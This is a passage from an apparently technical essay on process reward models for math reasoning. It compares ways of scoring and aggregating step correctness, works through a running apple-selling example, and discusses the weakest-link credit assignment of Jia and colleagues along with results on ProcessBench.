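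For twenty steps that are each correct with probability 0.98, the limits are 0.60 and 0.98, and the product is 0.67. The minimum thus gives the chain a score of 0.98, although it has a one-in-three chance of containing an error if errors are independent. Scoring by the minimum can also reverse a ranking. A five-step chain with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.85 has a product of 0.82, so under independence it is more likely to be sound than the twenty-step chain, but its minimum is lower, at 0.85 compared with 0.98.

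The product can also be too low. Suppose a PRM gives steps 3, 4 and 5 a score of 0.8 each only because all three assume that the bad apples go unsold, and the grocer's question may not mean that. The three steps are then either all right or all wrong, so the true probability that all three are right is 0.8, which is the minimum. The product is 0.51 because it counts the same doubt three times.

Conditional scores avoid this by giving each step the probability that it is correct given that all earlier steps are. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these scores is exactly the probability that every step is correct, even when errors are dependent. After step 3 gets 0.8 for the doubtful reading, steps 4 and 5 should get nearly 1. Most of the labels used by Lightman and colleagues stop at the first mistake, so their PRM learned mainly from steps whose predecessors were acceptable.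 That brings its scores close to conditional probabilities, although a low score for one step could still lower the next step's score.

If a PRM scores each prefix by estimating the probability that everything up to step t is correct, its last score already covers the whole chain. Multiplying all the prefix scores counts the estimated chance of an error at step 1 again at every later step. For the twenty-step chain with independent errors, the last prefix has a score of 0.67, but the product of all the prefix scores is about 0.014. Jia and colleagues trained their PRM to score prefixes, yet they multiplied its scores to rank finished chains. If the scores were accurate probabilities, multiplying them would too heavily penalise long chains and chains whose early steps are uncertain.

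### Chains and cables

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce objected to the chain as a model of good reasoning in his 1868 essay *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, because a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. He thought philosophers' reasoning should be like a cable, whose fibres can be very thin if they are numerous enough and closely connected.

If a chain needs all three of its steps, and each is sound with probability 0.8, the chain is sound with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. If the same three steps were independent arguments, each enough to establish the conclusion, at least one would be sound with probability 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 0.99.

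A solution to the apple problem can be a cable if it calculates the number of bags in two ways. One calculation subtracts the bad apples and divides the remaining 48 by 6 to get 8. The other uses the fact that 15 apples fill two and a half bags, so four crates fill 10 bags, and subtracts 2 bags for the 12 bad apples, which also gives 8. If the model makes a mistake in one calculation, notices the disagreement and keeps the other result, the answer doesn't depend on the mistake, but the minimum would still reject the chain.

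Two calculations by the same model are rarely independent, though. A model that misread the price would probably use the wrong price in both. A chain also better describes most written mathematics, where each line uses the one before it and nothing else supports the result. The weakest-link rule is right for steps that the answer needs but too strict for steps that have a substitute.

### Right answers from wrong steps

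*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) states the rule's claim about answers as two axioms, that a solution's final answer is right if every step is correct and wrong if any step is incorrect. It concludes that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it.

With unlimited rollouts from a model that could write any solution, the Math-Shepherd rule "correct if any rollout succeeds" would find exactly the steps that appear in some right solution. If the axioms were also true, causal and weakest-link attribution would then agree on every step. The repaired errors that make rollout labels wrong are also counterexamples to the second axiom.

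Errors can cancel, as when the model writes 60 − 12 = 42, then 42 ÷ 6 = 8, and still reaches $16. A reader who applies the rule's definition will rightly reject this chain, because its reasoning doesn't support its answer. But a correct answer doesn't show that every step is correct, and a training method that assumed it did would raise the scores of both false calculations.

A later step can also correct an earlier one. For example, the model may write 42, then replace it with 48 and continue. The definition is then open to dispute, because the reasoning that supports the final answer contains no error.

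The model may also never use the faulty step. A chain could contain the false statement that the bad apples would have filled three bags, when they would have filled two, and still solve the problem correctly. Jacovi and colleagues allow for this by ruling that irrelevant steps don't make a chain incorrect. The exception rarely applies in REVEAL, because 98.6% of the steps are relevant. It would probably matter more in long reasoning texts that contain abandoned attempts. But applying it requires a judge that can recognise irrelevant steps, and the language models Jacovi and colleagues tested, all from 2023 or earlier, labelled every step relevant.

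Taken literally, the axioms would make 60 − 12 = 42 a correct step in all these cases, because a right solution contains it. Dropping the second axiom makes more sense.

### How common they are

ProcessBench shows how often the second axiom fails. Across all four collections, 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers (31%) contain a faulty step. The share rises from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The GSM8K figure is based on only seven faulty solutions, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

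Zheng and colleagues believe they were the first to show that models make more such errors on harder problems even when they reach the right answer. They see this as a limitation of reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers.

The rates don't necessarily apply to newer models. Open models from 2024 or earlier wrote the ProcessBench solutions, and a stronger model may make fewer errors on the same problems. The trend with difficulty suggests that a stronger model could still have a high rate on problems near the limit of its ability, but that is a conjecture. The solutions the annotators discarded may also have contained more or fewer hidden errors than the rest.

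How much these errors damage a training set depends on what the labels describe. Suppose the chains have ten steps, and 51.8% of the chains labelled "right" contain exactly one faulty step. If each label concerns a single step, about 5% of the steps in these chains get a false "correct" label. If each label concerns a prefix, every prefix that contains the faulty step is falsely labelled "correct", which is about 28% of the prefixes when the error is equally likely at any step. Prefix labels avoid difficult judgments about individual steps after an error, but each hidden error produces more false labels.

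Jia and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tested their training method with such labels, using sets in which up to 20% of the chains labelled "correct" contained an error. The rates ProcessBench found were within that limit for GSM8K and MATH, but above it for the two harder collections.

### Wrong answers without an obvious wrong step

The first axiom implies that a wrong answer always comes from at least one wrong step, and this holds up much better. ProcessBench contains 1,700 solutions with wrong answers, and its counts imply that the annotators found an error in every one. For instance, they found no errors in 193 of the 400 GSM8K solutions, and all 193 have right answers.

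This evidence is somewhat circular, because annotators who compare a wrong answer with a reference solution know there is an error and will keep looking until they find a step to mark. The data also exclude solutions on which annotators couldn't agree. In some chains, convention largely determines which step they mark.

Omissions are one such case. Suppose a chain leaves out the step that subtracts the bad apples: 4 × 15 = 60, 60 ÷ 6 = 10, 10 × $2 = $20. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader could place the error in the plan, which lacks the subtraction, or in the division, which includes the bad apples. Both answers are reasonable, but a test that accepts only one location for the first error would mark one of them wrong.

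Misread questions raise the same difficulty. Suppose the model thinks each crate has 12 bad apples. It writes 4 × 12 = 48 bad apples, 60 − 48 = 12 good ones, 12 ÷ 6 = 2 bags and 2 × $2 = $4. If it first writes "each crate has 12 bad apples", that sentence is false and is the step to blame. If the misreading appears only in the multiplication, the arithmetic is correct but answers a different question.

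The first axiom holds in these cases if a step must follow from the question as well as from the earlier steps. Jia and colleagues' definition of an erroneous step allows this reading because the preceding context can include the question. Jacovi and colleagues explicitly judge logical steps against both the question and the earlier steps. But a PRM that checks only arithmetic will detect no error in either chain.

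A sound chain can be labeled "wrong" because of a grading mistake. Lightman and colleagues note that automatic answer checking occasionally misgrades a solution. For example, a checker might reject "sixteen dollars" because the reference answer is "16". The rule would then imply an error where there is none, and taking the minimum would assign that error to whichever valid step had the lowest score.

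### Chains that correct themselves

Suppose a model writes 60 − 12 = 42, then "Wait, 60 − 12 is 48", and goes on to the right answer. Using the minimum step score gives the whole chain the score of the line the model retracted. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues object that penalising the weakest step can overemphasise detours and draw a model away from coherent reasoning. They instead combine the scores of all the steps, with weights that depend partly on each step's position.

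Jia and colleagues keep the rule but change what it applies to. They represent the reasoning as a graph in which each premise or conclusion is a node, and arrows run from each node to the conclusions that depend on it. A new step normally adds nodes, but when the model retracts a conclusion, the corresponding nodes and arrows disappear. The PRM then receives the remaining reasoning, rewritten as an ordinary chain.

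In the example, the graph contains an error after the model writes 42 and no error after it replaces 42 with 48. The PRM's estimated probability of error might go from 0.03 to 0.95 and back to 0.04. Jia and colleagues propose judging each step by how much it changes this probability, so the false subtraction gets blame and the correction gets credit. The weakest-link rule still applies to each version of the graph, because an error can be removed only by retracting it, not by adding more steps.

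This is a good answer in principle, but Jia and colleagues offer it as a conceptual extension and report no experiment. A person or program must first decide which conclusions the model has retracted. This is easy when the model writes "Wait" but hard when it continues with 48 without comment, because the text then contains two incompatible numbers and no retraction. The final graph also omits failed attempts, so a model that guessed twenty times and retracted nineteen guesses ends with the same graph as one that was right the first time. The graph is therefore more suitable for judging whether an answer has support than for judging how reliably the model reasons.

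Even with the graph, the chain with two cancelling errors would still fail, because both errors are part of the final derivation. The unused remark about three bags would also still count against its chain, since Jia and colleagues count an error in any node, but removing the nodes that don't lead to the final answer would have the same effect as the exception Jacovi and colleagues make for irrelevant steps.

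Another approach is to label steps after the first error individually. In *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several fields, the labelling instructions say a step can count as good if it corrects an earlier mistake or takes a logical approach that eventually proves to be the wrong direction. A PRM trained on such labels could recognise a correction, which *AutoPRM* would label incorrect like every other step after the first error.

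New labels don't solve the problem if the aggregation stays the same. The retracted 42 still has a low score, so the chain also scores low under both the minimum and the product. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* observes that, in the ideal case, the labels of steps after an error have no effect on a solution's score. Once one factor is zero, the product stays zero. Credit for a correction can therefore affect the chain score only if the formula lets a later step cancel an earlier one.

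The *VersaPRM* instructions also count a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort. A valid step can thus get the same label as a false one. If one bad step is enough to reject a chain, the rule will reject some sound solutions merely because they are hard to check.

### False alarms and the length of a chain

A rule that rejects a chain for a single wrong step also rejects it for a single false alarm. If a PRM wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, independently of one another, the rule accepts a correct chain of n steps with probability 0.97ⁿ.

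| Steps in a correct chain | Wrongly flagged | Per-step false-alarm rate needed to flag only 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 1.02% |
| 20 | 46% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 78% | 0.10% |
| 144 | 99% | 0.04% |

The length in the last row is the average number of sentences in the reasoning texts that Bogdan and colleagues resampled. If each sentence counted as a step, a PRM that accepts 97% of correct steps would reject almost every correct text of that length.

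In practice, false alarms probably often occur together, for example because a PRM gives low scores to an unusual notation throughout a solution. The share of correct 20-step chains affected ranges from 3% if the alarms always coincide to 60% if they never do. The true rate for a particular PRM has to be measured on complete chains, because its single-step accuracy isn't enough to determine it.

False alarms also make it harder to find the first error in chains that contain one. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that, with a constant error rate per step, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. The same holds for the first false alarm in a correct chain, which comes at about step 33 on average if the false-alarm rate is 3% per step. If the first real error is at step 10, the PRM accepts all nine correct steps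 before it in 76% of cases. If it then flags the error 80% of the time, it identifies the right step in only 61% of such chains.

A stricter threshold for flagging a step reduces false alarms but misses more errors. The best threshold depends on how many of the chains are faulty. For example, a PRM might flag 90% of errors and 3% of correct steps in 20-step chains, where each faulty chain has a single error. If 80% of the chains are faulty, 89% of the flagged chains contain an error, but if 20% are faulty, only 34% do.

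REVEAL's strongest evidence for checking steps separately comes from a test in which Jacovi and colleagues asked four language models to judge each chain as a whole, and then to judge its steps and reject the chain if any step failed. Checking the steps raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect chains, from 61.9 to 76.4 for PaLM 2, from 35.6 to 71.9 for GPT-3, and by 13 to 19 points for the other two models. But about 80% of the chains were incorrect, which favours a method that rejects readily. The gain came mainly from incorrect chains, and the F1 for correct chains stayed between 30% and 56% with both methods. The result might be less favourable to checking steps if the chains came from a strong model and were mostly sound.

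REVEAL also shows how quickly small failure rates accumulate. Its answers average 3.4 steps, and 87.5% of the logical steps are correct, yet only 200 of the 1,002 answers pass every check. Most of the failures are factual. In 77.3% of the answers, the retrieved Wikipedia passages don't fully support at least one factual step, while 18.5% of the answers contain a logical error. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. The rule therefore rejected some answers because the search had found the wrong passage, or because confirming the step from the passage required further reasoning.

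The number of steps in a solution depends partly on how someone divides it. If one step with a probability of 0.96 becomes two steps of 0.98 each, the product stays at about 0.96, as it should, because the reasoning hasn't changed. The minimum rises from 0.96 to 0.98, so the solution scores higher merely for using smaller steps. But the product can penalize extra steps, because real PRMs may seldom give even a trivial step a score of exactly 1. If each harmless restatement, such as "so there are 48 good apples", gets 0.98, ten of them lower the product by 18% and leave a minimum of 0.98 or less unchanged. Lightman and colleagues report that the product creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps. Some of that bias is justified, since a longer argument has more places to go wrong, but it would also lower the score of a careful writer who spells out every line.

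## Learning to find the weakest link from final answers alone

To apply the weakest-link rule to the faulty apple chain, a reader must first find the wrong step. A PRM that learns from final answers can't do this at first, because it is still learning how to find wrong steps. If a half-trained PRM picks the step to blame, it may pick badly, and training then reinforces the mistake. Jia and colleagues try to avoid this by spreading the blame over the chain according to the PRM's current scores, so that the division of blame and the scores can improve together. They call the method learnable credit assignment.

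### Chains as bags of prefixes

The method comes from multiple-instance learning, where each label applies to a group of examples (a bag) rather than to the individual examples (instances). McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, use this approach to train sound detectors. A ten-second recording might be labeled "siren" with no indication of when the siren sounds, and the detector has to learn the timing from many such recordings.

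*Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) sets out the usual assumption that a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance and negative otherwise. If "positive" means faulty, this is the weakest-link rule. Jia and colleagues treat the chain as the bag and its prefixes as the instances. The faulty apple chain is then a bag of five prefixes, and the last three are positive. The PRM gives each prefix t a probability of error pₜ. A pooling function (another name for an aggregation formula) combines these into a probability p̂ for the whole chain. Training compares only p̂ with the final-answer label.

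The last prefix of a chain contains all the earlier ones, so the whole chain can be judged from it alone. In an audio recording, by contrast, silence at the end doesn't indicate whether a siren sounded earlier.

### Why the maximum settled on the last prefix

The most direct pooling function for the weakest-link rule is the maximum, which makes p̂ the highest of the five error probabilities. Jia and colleagues tried it first, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a PRM on the Math-Shepherd chains with final-answer labels. The PRM's F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench rose and then collapsed. On 1,024 wrong chains, the trained PRM's error probabilities stayed near zero at every early position and jumped at the last step, so it had in effect become an outcome reward model.

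The loss depends only on the highest score in the chain, so it did not favor any other behavior. Suppose one PRM scores the prefixes of the faulty apple chain 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, matching the true labels, and another scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The maximum is 1 in both cases, so both have the same loss. The second pattern is probably easier to learn, since it only requires judging a finished solution, including its answer. Once the last prefix has the highest score in most wrong chains, training directly raises only that score in those chains, not the scores of the prefixes that end with steps 3 and 4.

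Researchers had encountered a similar problem in sound detection. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) warns that sending the gradient to a single moment may make a detector miss many others. McFee and colleagues add that the scores are essentially random early in training, so a randomly chosen instance determines each update.

A second candidate is the noisy-or function, 1 − Π(1 − pₜ), which is the product rule for step scores written in terms of errors. It gives every instance a training signal. But when the instances are prefixes, it counts the chance of an early error again at every later step, as any product of prefix scores does.

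### Softmax-weighted-sum pooling

Jia and colleagues replace the maximum with a weighted average in which prefixes with higher error probabilities count for more:

wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ.

The weights add up to 1. The temperature α controls how unequal they are, and the weighted average approaches the maximum as α shrinks and the mean as α grows. The table applies the formula to invented error probabilities for the faulty apple chain. Each column covers the prefix that ends with the given step.

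| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Chain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | |
| Weight, mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Weight, temperature 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Weight, temperature 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Weight, maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

At a temperature of 0.2, the three faulty prefixes share almost all the weight fairly evenly. At a temperature of 1, the two correct prefixes together still get more than a fifth of the weight. Better scores could not change this much, because error probabilities lie between 0 and 1. At temperature α, the largest weight can therefore be at most e^(1/α) times the smallest, which is about 148 times at a temperature of 0.2 but only 2.7 times at a temperature of 1.

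Jia and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their main experiments, which puts the method close to averaging, the rule they criticise. McFee and colleagues prove a bound that makes this clearer for long chains. With 20 prefixes at temperature 1, no prefix can have more than 12.5% of the weight or less than 1.9%, whereas the mean gives each 5%. McFee and colleagues found that this form of pooling behaves increasingly like plain averaging as the number of pooled items grows, and they added an adjustable parameter to correct it. Their parameter is 1/α, so the formula dates from 2018. Jia and colleagues contribute its use on reasoning chains and a theorem about when it finds the right labels.

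The weighted sum removes the tie that made the maximum fail. The next table gives the faulty apple chain's score for three ways of marking its prefixes. Each marked prefix has an error probability of 1, and the others have 0.

| Prefixes marked as faulty | Maximum | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last | 1 | 0.974 | 0.40 |
| The last three, as is true | 1 | 0.996 | 0.80 |
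| All five | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because the answer is wrong, a higher chain score means a lower loss. With the weighted sum, the true marking therefore has a lower loss than the one that flags only the last prefix. But marking all five prefixes as faulty has an even lower loss. Only right chains can prevent the PRM from learning to do that, so the method relies on them, as uniform attribution does. The right apple chain begins with the same two correct steps. If the PRM marked those two prefixes as faulty, the right chain would score 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.99 at temperature 0.2, when it should score 0.

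A high temperature also penalises true labels when an error comes late. In a 20-step chain whose only mistake is in the last step, 19 prefixes are correct and one is faulty. Perfect error probabilities give this chain a score of 0.89 at temperature 0.2 but only 0.125 at temperature 1, where the PRM can reduce the loss by falsely raising the error probabilities of the 19 correct prefixes. But a high temperature also encourages the PRM to mark every faulty prefix, and Jia and colleagues think this is why more even weighting helped on Olympiad problems, where errors are common.

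Jia and colleagues trained the PRM without human step labels, but they needed such labels to choose its most important setting, the temperature. Final-answer labels can't be used to find the best temperature because they don't show whether the PRM has found the right step. Jia and colleagues therefore tried values from 0.1 to 2.0 and kept the one with the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which has human step labels.

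### The consistency theorem

Jia and colleagues prove that, at a small enough temperature, the true prefix labels uniquely minimize the expected loss, apart from prefixes that occur with probability zero. They also prove that if the expected loss of a sequence of PRMs approaches this minimum, the PRMs must approach the true labels. These guarantees are stronger than those for most pooling methods, and they rule out the collapsed PRM as a minimizer of the expected loss.

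The theorem describes the global minimum of the expected loss but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. The expected loss is an average over all the chains that the process behind the data could produce, and a real training set contains only a sample of them. The theorem also requires a chain to be labeled "wrong" exactly when it contains an error, although right answers sometimes rest on wrong steps.

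The proof also uses a condition that Jia and colleagues call the M-assumption. There must be a single finite number M such that, for every set of correct prefixes that occurs with positive probability, a chain containing at least one of those prefixes is at most M times as likely to be faulty as error-free.

### Correct prefixes must be completable

The M-assumption has a simple consequence for individual prefixes. What follows is a calculation from the assumption and not one of Jia and colleagues' theorems. Take one correct prefix x that occurs with positive probability, and let r be the share of chains containing x that have no error anywhere. The remaining share, 1 − r, is faulty. The assumption requires

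(1 − r)/r ≤ M, and therefore r ≥ 1/(1 + M).

The model that wrote the data must complete every correct prefix without an error at least 10% of the time if M is 9, and at least 1% of the time if M is 99. A correct prefix that the model can never complete correctly violates the assumption for every M.

This quantity closely resembles the rollout success rate. If a chain is right exactly when it has no errors, r is the success rate of the model that wrote the data, measured from x. Weakest-link learning therefore still depends on what a model can do after a step, but less than Math-Shepherd does. Math-Shepherd uses the success rate as the step's label, so a correct step before a hard problem may get a low score. The theorem only requires the rate to stay above a minimum, and a correct prefix with a rate of 10% can have the same ideal score as one with a rate of 90%.

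Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a learner that sees only outcomes can test whether a step is valid only through differences in those outcomes. If every chain that begins with a certain correct opening fails, the labels are the same as if the opening were wrong.

In practice the difficulty starts earlier, because an exact prefix of more than a few steps may occur only once in the training data. If that one occurrence is in a wrong chain, no right chain in the data contains the prefix. The PRM must then generalise from similar prefixes that led to right answers, which the theorem does not cover.

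The M-assumption also determines how small the temperature must be. The table gives approximate upper limits derived from the inequalities in the proof.

| M | Lowest allowed rate of error-free completion | Temperature limit, chains of up to 5 steps | Temperature limit, chains of up to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.078 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.034 | 0.017 |

The proof requires a temperature below 0.5 for chains of any length, so its guarantee doesn't cover the temperature of 1 used in the main experiments. The true labels may still be the best solution at somewhat higher temperatures than the proof allows, because its inequalities are only sufficient conditions.

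A very low temperature causes a different problem. At 0.034, flagging only the last prefix of the faulty apple chain gives a loss less than a trillionth higher than flagging the correct three. The true labels are still the unique minimum, but no real training run could detect the difference. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical consistency and practical results favor different temperatures.

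### Holding the weights fixed

The weights depend on the error probabilities, so an ordinary gradient changes p̂ in two ways. It changes the probabilities themselves, and it also shifts weight between prefixes. The full derivative is

∂p̂/∂pₜ = (wₜ/α)(α + pₜ − p̂).

If a prefix has a higher error probability than the whole chain, the second factor makes its push larger. If its error probability is more than α below p̂, the push changes sign. Jia and colleagues worry that an early mistake could reinforce itself in this way, so they use a stop-gradient, which treats the weights as constants when calculating the update. The derivative is then wₜ.

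Suppose a PRM early in training gives its highest error probability to the harmless prefix ending with step 2 of the faulty apple chain. The scores below are invented, and the temperature is 0.2.

| Prefix ends with | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Full derivative | −0.02 | 0.93 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
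| With the weights held fixed | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

With the full derivative, nearly all the blame goes to the correct multiplication, and training even lowers the error probability of a faulty prefix. With fixed weights, the multiplication still gets the most blame, but the three faulty prefixes together get 38%. Other chains then have a better chance of correcting the mistake.

At this temperature, the stop-gradient raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 62.5 to 64.3. The gain was about three points on OlympiadBench but only 0.2 on MATH. This modest improvement was measured on a single pair of trained models.

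The stop-gradient also widens the distance between the theorem and the method. It leaves the loss and its minimum unchanged, but the updates no longer follow the slope of that loss. A short calculation shows what this can mean. Suppose that a PRM already has the true labels and that all chains have n prefixes, of which k are faulty in every wrong chain. Raising the error probability of a correct prefix slightly lowers the loss on each wrong chain that contains it, at a rate of 1/(k e^(1/α)) when the weights are fixed. It raises the loss on each right chain at a rate of 1/n. The updates keep the prefix at zero only if

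r > 1 / (1 + (k/n) e^(1/α)),

where r is again its rate of error-free completion.

For five-step chains with an error at step 3, the threshold is about 1% at temperature 0.2 but 38% at temperature 1. If the error is at step 5 instead, the threshold at temperature 1 rises to 65%. Below these rates, training moves a correct prefix away from its true label even when the PRM starts with perfect scores, though not necessarily far enough for the PRM to flag the prefix. Still, at temperature 1 a valid step before a difficult one can get some blame for later errors, the same fault Jia and colleagues find in causal attribution.

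### Tests with labels made from step marks

For the stop-gradient comparison and two other tests, Jia and colleagues built a set of 30,000 chains from PRM800K, in which human labellers had marked the first error. Instead of using final-answer labels, they labelled a chain "wrong" if it contained a marked error and "correct" if it did not, then discarded the error positions. Half the chains contained an error. The base model was Qwen3-4B, which is newer than the one in the main experiments.

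These labels give the PRM less information than step marks do, but they are much cleaner than final-answer labels. Apart from human mistakes, they make the weakest-link rule true by construction, so the tests measure whether the method can locate errors when its central assumption holds. In the main experiments, the method was trained on final answers and reached an average F1 of only 40.2, although the base model, data and temperature were also different.

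One test compared softmax-weighted-sum pooling with four other pooling functions. Instance pooling takes the mean of the error probabilities, and embedding pooling takes the mean of the model's internal representations before scoring them. Attention pooling and conjunctive pooling learn their weights separately from the error probabilities. The softmax-weighted sum at temperature 0.2 had the highest F1, close to that of a PRM trained on the human step marks.

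The result fits the formula, because a prefix can gain weight in the softmax-weighted sum only by having a higher error probability. The same scores therefore assign blame and locate the error. In attention pooling, by contrast, a separate part of the model produces the weights. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), which developed that approach, describes these weights as only a proxy for the scores of an instance classifier. It also calls the mean "definitely a bad" way to pool instance scores, which counts against the softmax-weighted sum because its main setting is close to the mean.

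The comparison somewhat favours the winning method, because Jia and colleagues tried several temperatures for it and chose the one with the best F1 on ProcessBench, the same benchmark used for the comparison. The maximum was not among the four competing methods, and the earlier experiment in which it collapsed used different data and a different base model, so that result isn't directly comparable with these.

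For the test with false labels, Jia and colleagues replaced some of the correct chains with faulty ones but kept the label "correct".

| Share of "correct" chains with an error | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3 |
| 5% | 62.4 |
| 10% | 62.4 |
| 15% | 62.8 |
| 20% | 62.0 |

The total loss of 2.4 points is small, and most of it appears at the lowest noise rate. With 15% false labels the PRM did slightly better than with 5%, so some of these differences are probably chance variation between training runs.

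Natural false labels may do more harm than the replacements did. The replacements were faulty chains of all kinds, so they did little to train the PRM to accept any particular error. When a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, the flaw is likely to be one that often leaves the answer intact, such as an unjustified leap to a true statement. A PRM trained on many such chains could learn to accept unjustified leaps. More data would reinforce this bias, whereas the effects of random mistakes tend to average out.

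The last test goes beyond mathematics, using MMLU-Pro-CoT, the dataset behind *VersaPRM*. It contains model-written answers to multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, health and physics. Jia and colleagues again turned step marks into chain labels and discarded the marks. Their PRM reached an F1 of 46.0 on held-out chains, compared with 49.5 for one trained on the marks. The two models accepted only 33.1% and 36.4% of the error-free chains, respectively.

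Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced these step labels by looking for the first bad step in each chain, given the reference answer. *VersaPRM* reports a manual check of 90 chains that agreed with 83% of the "correct" labels and 70% of the "incorrect" ones, and estimates that about 75% of all the chains are labeled correctly. When the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps were removed from the instructions, agreement on the correct chains fell to 7%. An F1 score against such labels partly measures how well a PRM matches Llama's judgments, including the wrong ones.

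The data format may also have made weakest-link learning easier. The labelling procedure discarded every step after the first bad one, so a faulty chain ends at its error and only its last prefix is faulty. If Jia and colleagues kept this format, flagging only the last prefix would be correct and not a degenerate solution. The PRM would also have to flag most errors without seeing a final answer, because most faulty chains would stop before reaching one. This would fit the temperature that worked best here, 0.03, which is close to the maximum. The small gap between the two PRMs is therefore encouraging evidence that the method works in other fields, but weak evidence that it can find an error in the middle of a complete chain.

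### Letting a judge reason before its verdict

Another way to break the circle needs no pooling formula. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a language model as a judge. The judge reads a finished chain, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the final-answer label and 0 otherwise, and the step labels don't affect the reward. GRPO then gives every token of the judge's response the same advantage, which applies uniform attribution to the judge's reasoning instead of the chain under review.

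The method works if checking the steps is the best way to reach the right verdict. A judge that detects the error in 60 − 12 = 42 will correctly reject the apple chain, and training makes such checking more likely. Training on only 3,200 labelled chains raised the F1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2.

The written reasoning seems to be essential. Fan and colleagues trained a related model with and without it. With written reasoning, the model's F1 started at 63.8 and rose by 13.9 points. When the model output its labels directly, its F1 started at 47.5 and rose by only 0.7 points. Training probably strengthened the model's existing ability to check steps, whereas the PRMs of Jia and colleagues had to learn their step scores through a newly added classifier.

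Fan and colleagues support the method with a lower limit on how much information the judge's reasoning must contain about the step labels. The limit is the uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning, minus a term for the judge's remaining errors, minus any uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if all the step labels were known. Suppose that half the chains are right, the judge initially cannot tell which, and its final verdict is wrong 10% of the time. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the limit is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

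A judge could fully satisfy this limit and still be unable to tell which step was wrong. A verdict of "wrong" already gives some information about the step labels, because it implies that at least one step is bad. The limit is never more than one bit, but identifying the first error in a five-step chain, or reporting that there is none, can take up to 2.6 bits.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models in the experiments, failed in a similar way. As training continued, its verdicts kept improving, but its F1 for locating errors peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that, like the PRM with maximum pooling, it learned a shortcut to the verdict that didn't depend on checking steps carefully. A version of the model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 already tended more to check step by step, and it improved on both measures and then remained stable.

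The gains were also smaller on agent tasks, where the best average improvement in finding the first error was 5.4 percentage points. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, in which case the log may contain no invalid step for the judge to find. For mathematics, Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when the accuracy of the verdicts levels off and the judge's responses start getting shorter, both of which can be measured without step labels.

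## Which rule finds the wrong step: the measured comparison

The three rules differ most on chains where the answer and the steps don't match. The table lists five versions of the apple chain and the signal each rule would take from final answers alone. The causal column assumes hard labels from a few rollouts, and the weakest-link column assumes the PRM has learned to recognise the false subtraction in step 3.

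| Chain | First error | Uniform | Causal | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error: 60 − 12 = 42, answer $14 | Step 3 | Blames every step | Blames step 3, or only later steps if a rollout repairs the 42 | Blames step 3 |
| Two independent errors: 42 and a price of $3, answer $21 | Step 3 | Blames every step | Same as for one error | Blames step 3 |
| Cancelling errors: 42, then 42 ÷ 6 = 8, answer $16 | Step 3 | Credits every step | Blames step 3 if all rollouts fail, but credits the false division | Credits every step |
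| Corrected error: 42, then 48, answer $16 | Step 3, or none if the correction counts | Credits every step | Blames step 3 if all rollouts fail, and credits the correction | Credits every step |
| Correct but hard start: the crate-by-crate plan, answer $16 | None | Credits every step | Blames the plan if all rollouts fail | Credits every step |

When the answer is right, uniform and weakest-link attribution give the same signal because neither assigns blame to any step. Only causal attribution can assign blame in such a chain, so it can identify a false step but can also wrongly blame the valid plan in the last row.

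These signals come from single chains. Over many chains, uniform and weakest-link learning can also come to penalize the crate-by-crate plan if it rarely leads to a right answer. If the predictions hold for real models, uniform attribution should produce many false alarms, and hard rollout labels should miss errors that a completer can repair. Weakest-link learning should be best at locating errors in chains with wrong answers.

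### Six methods on ProcessBench

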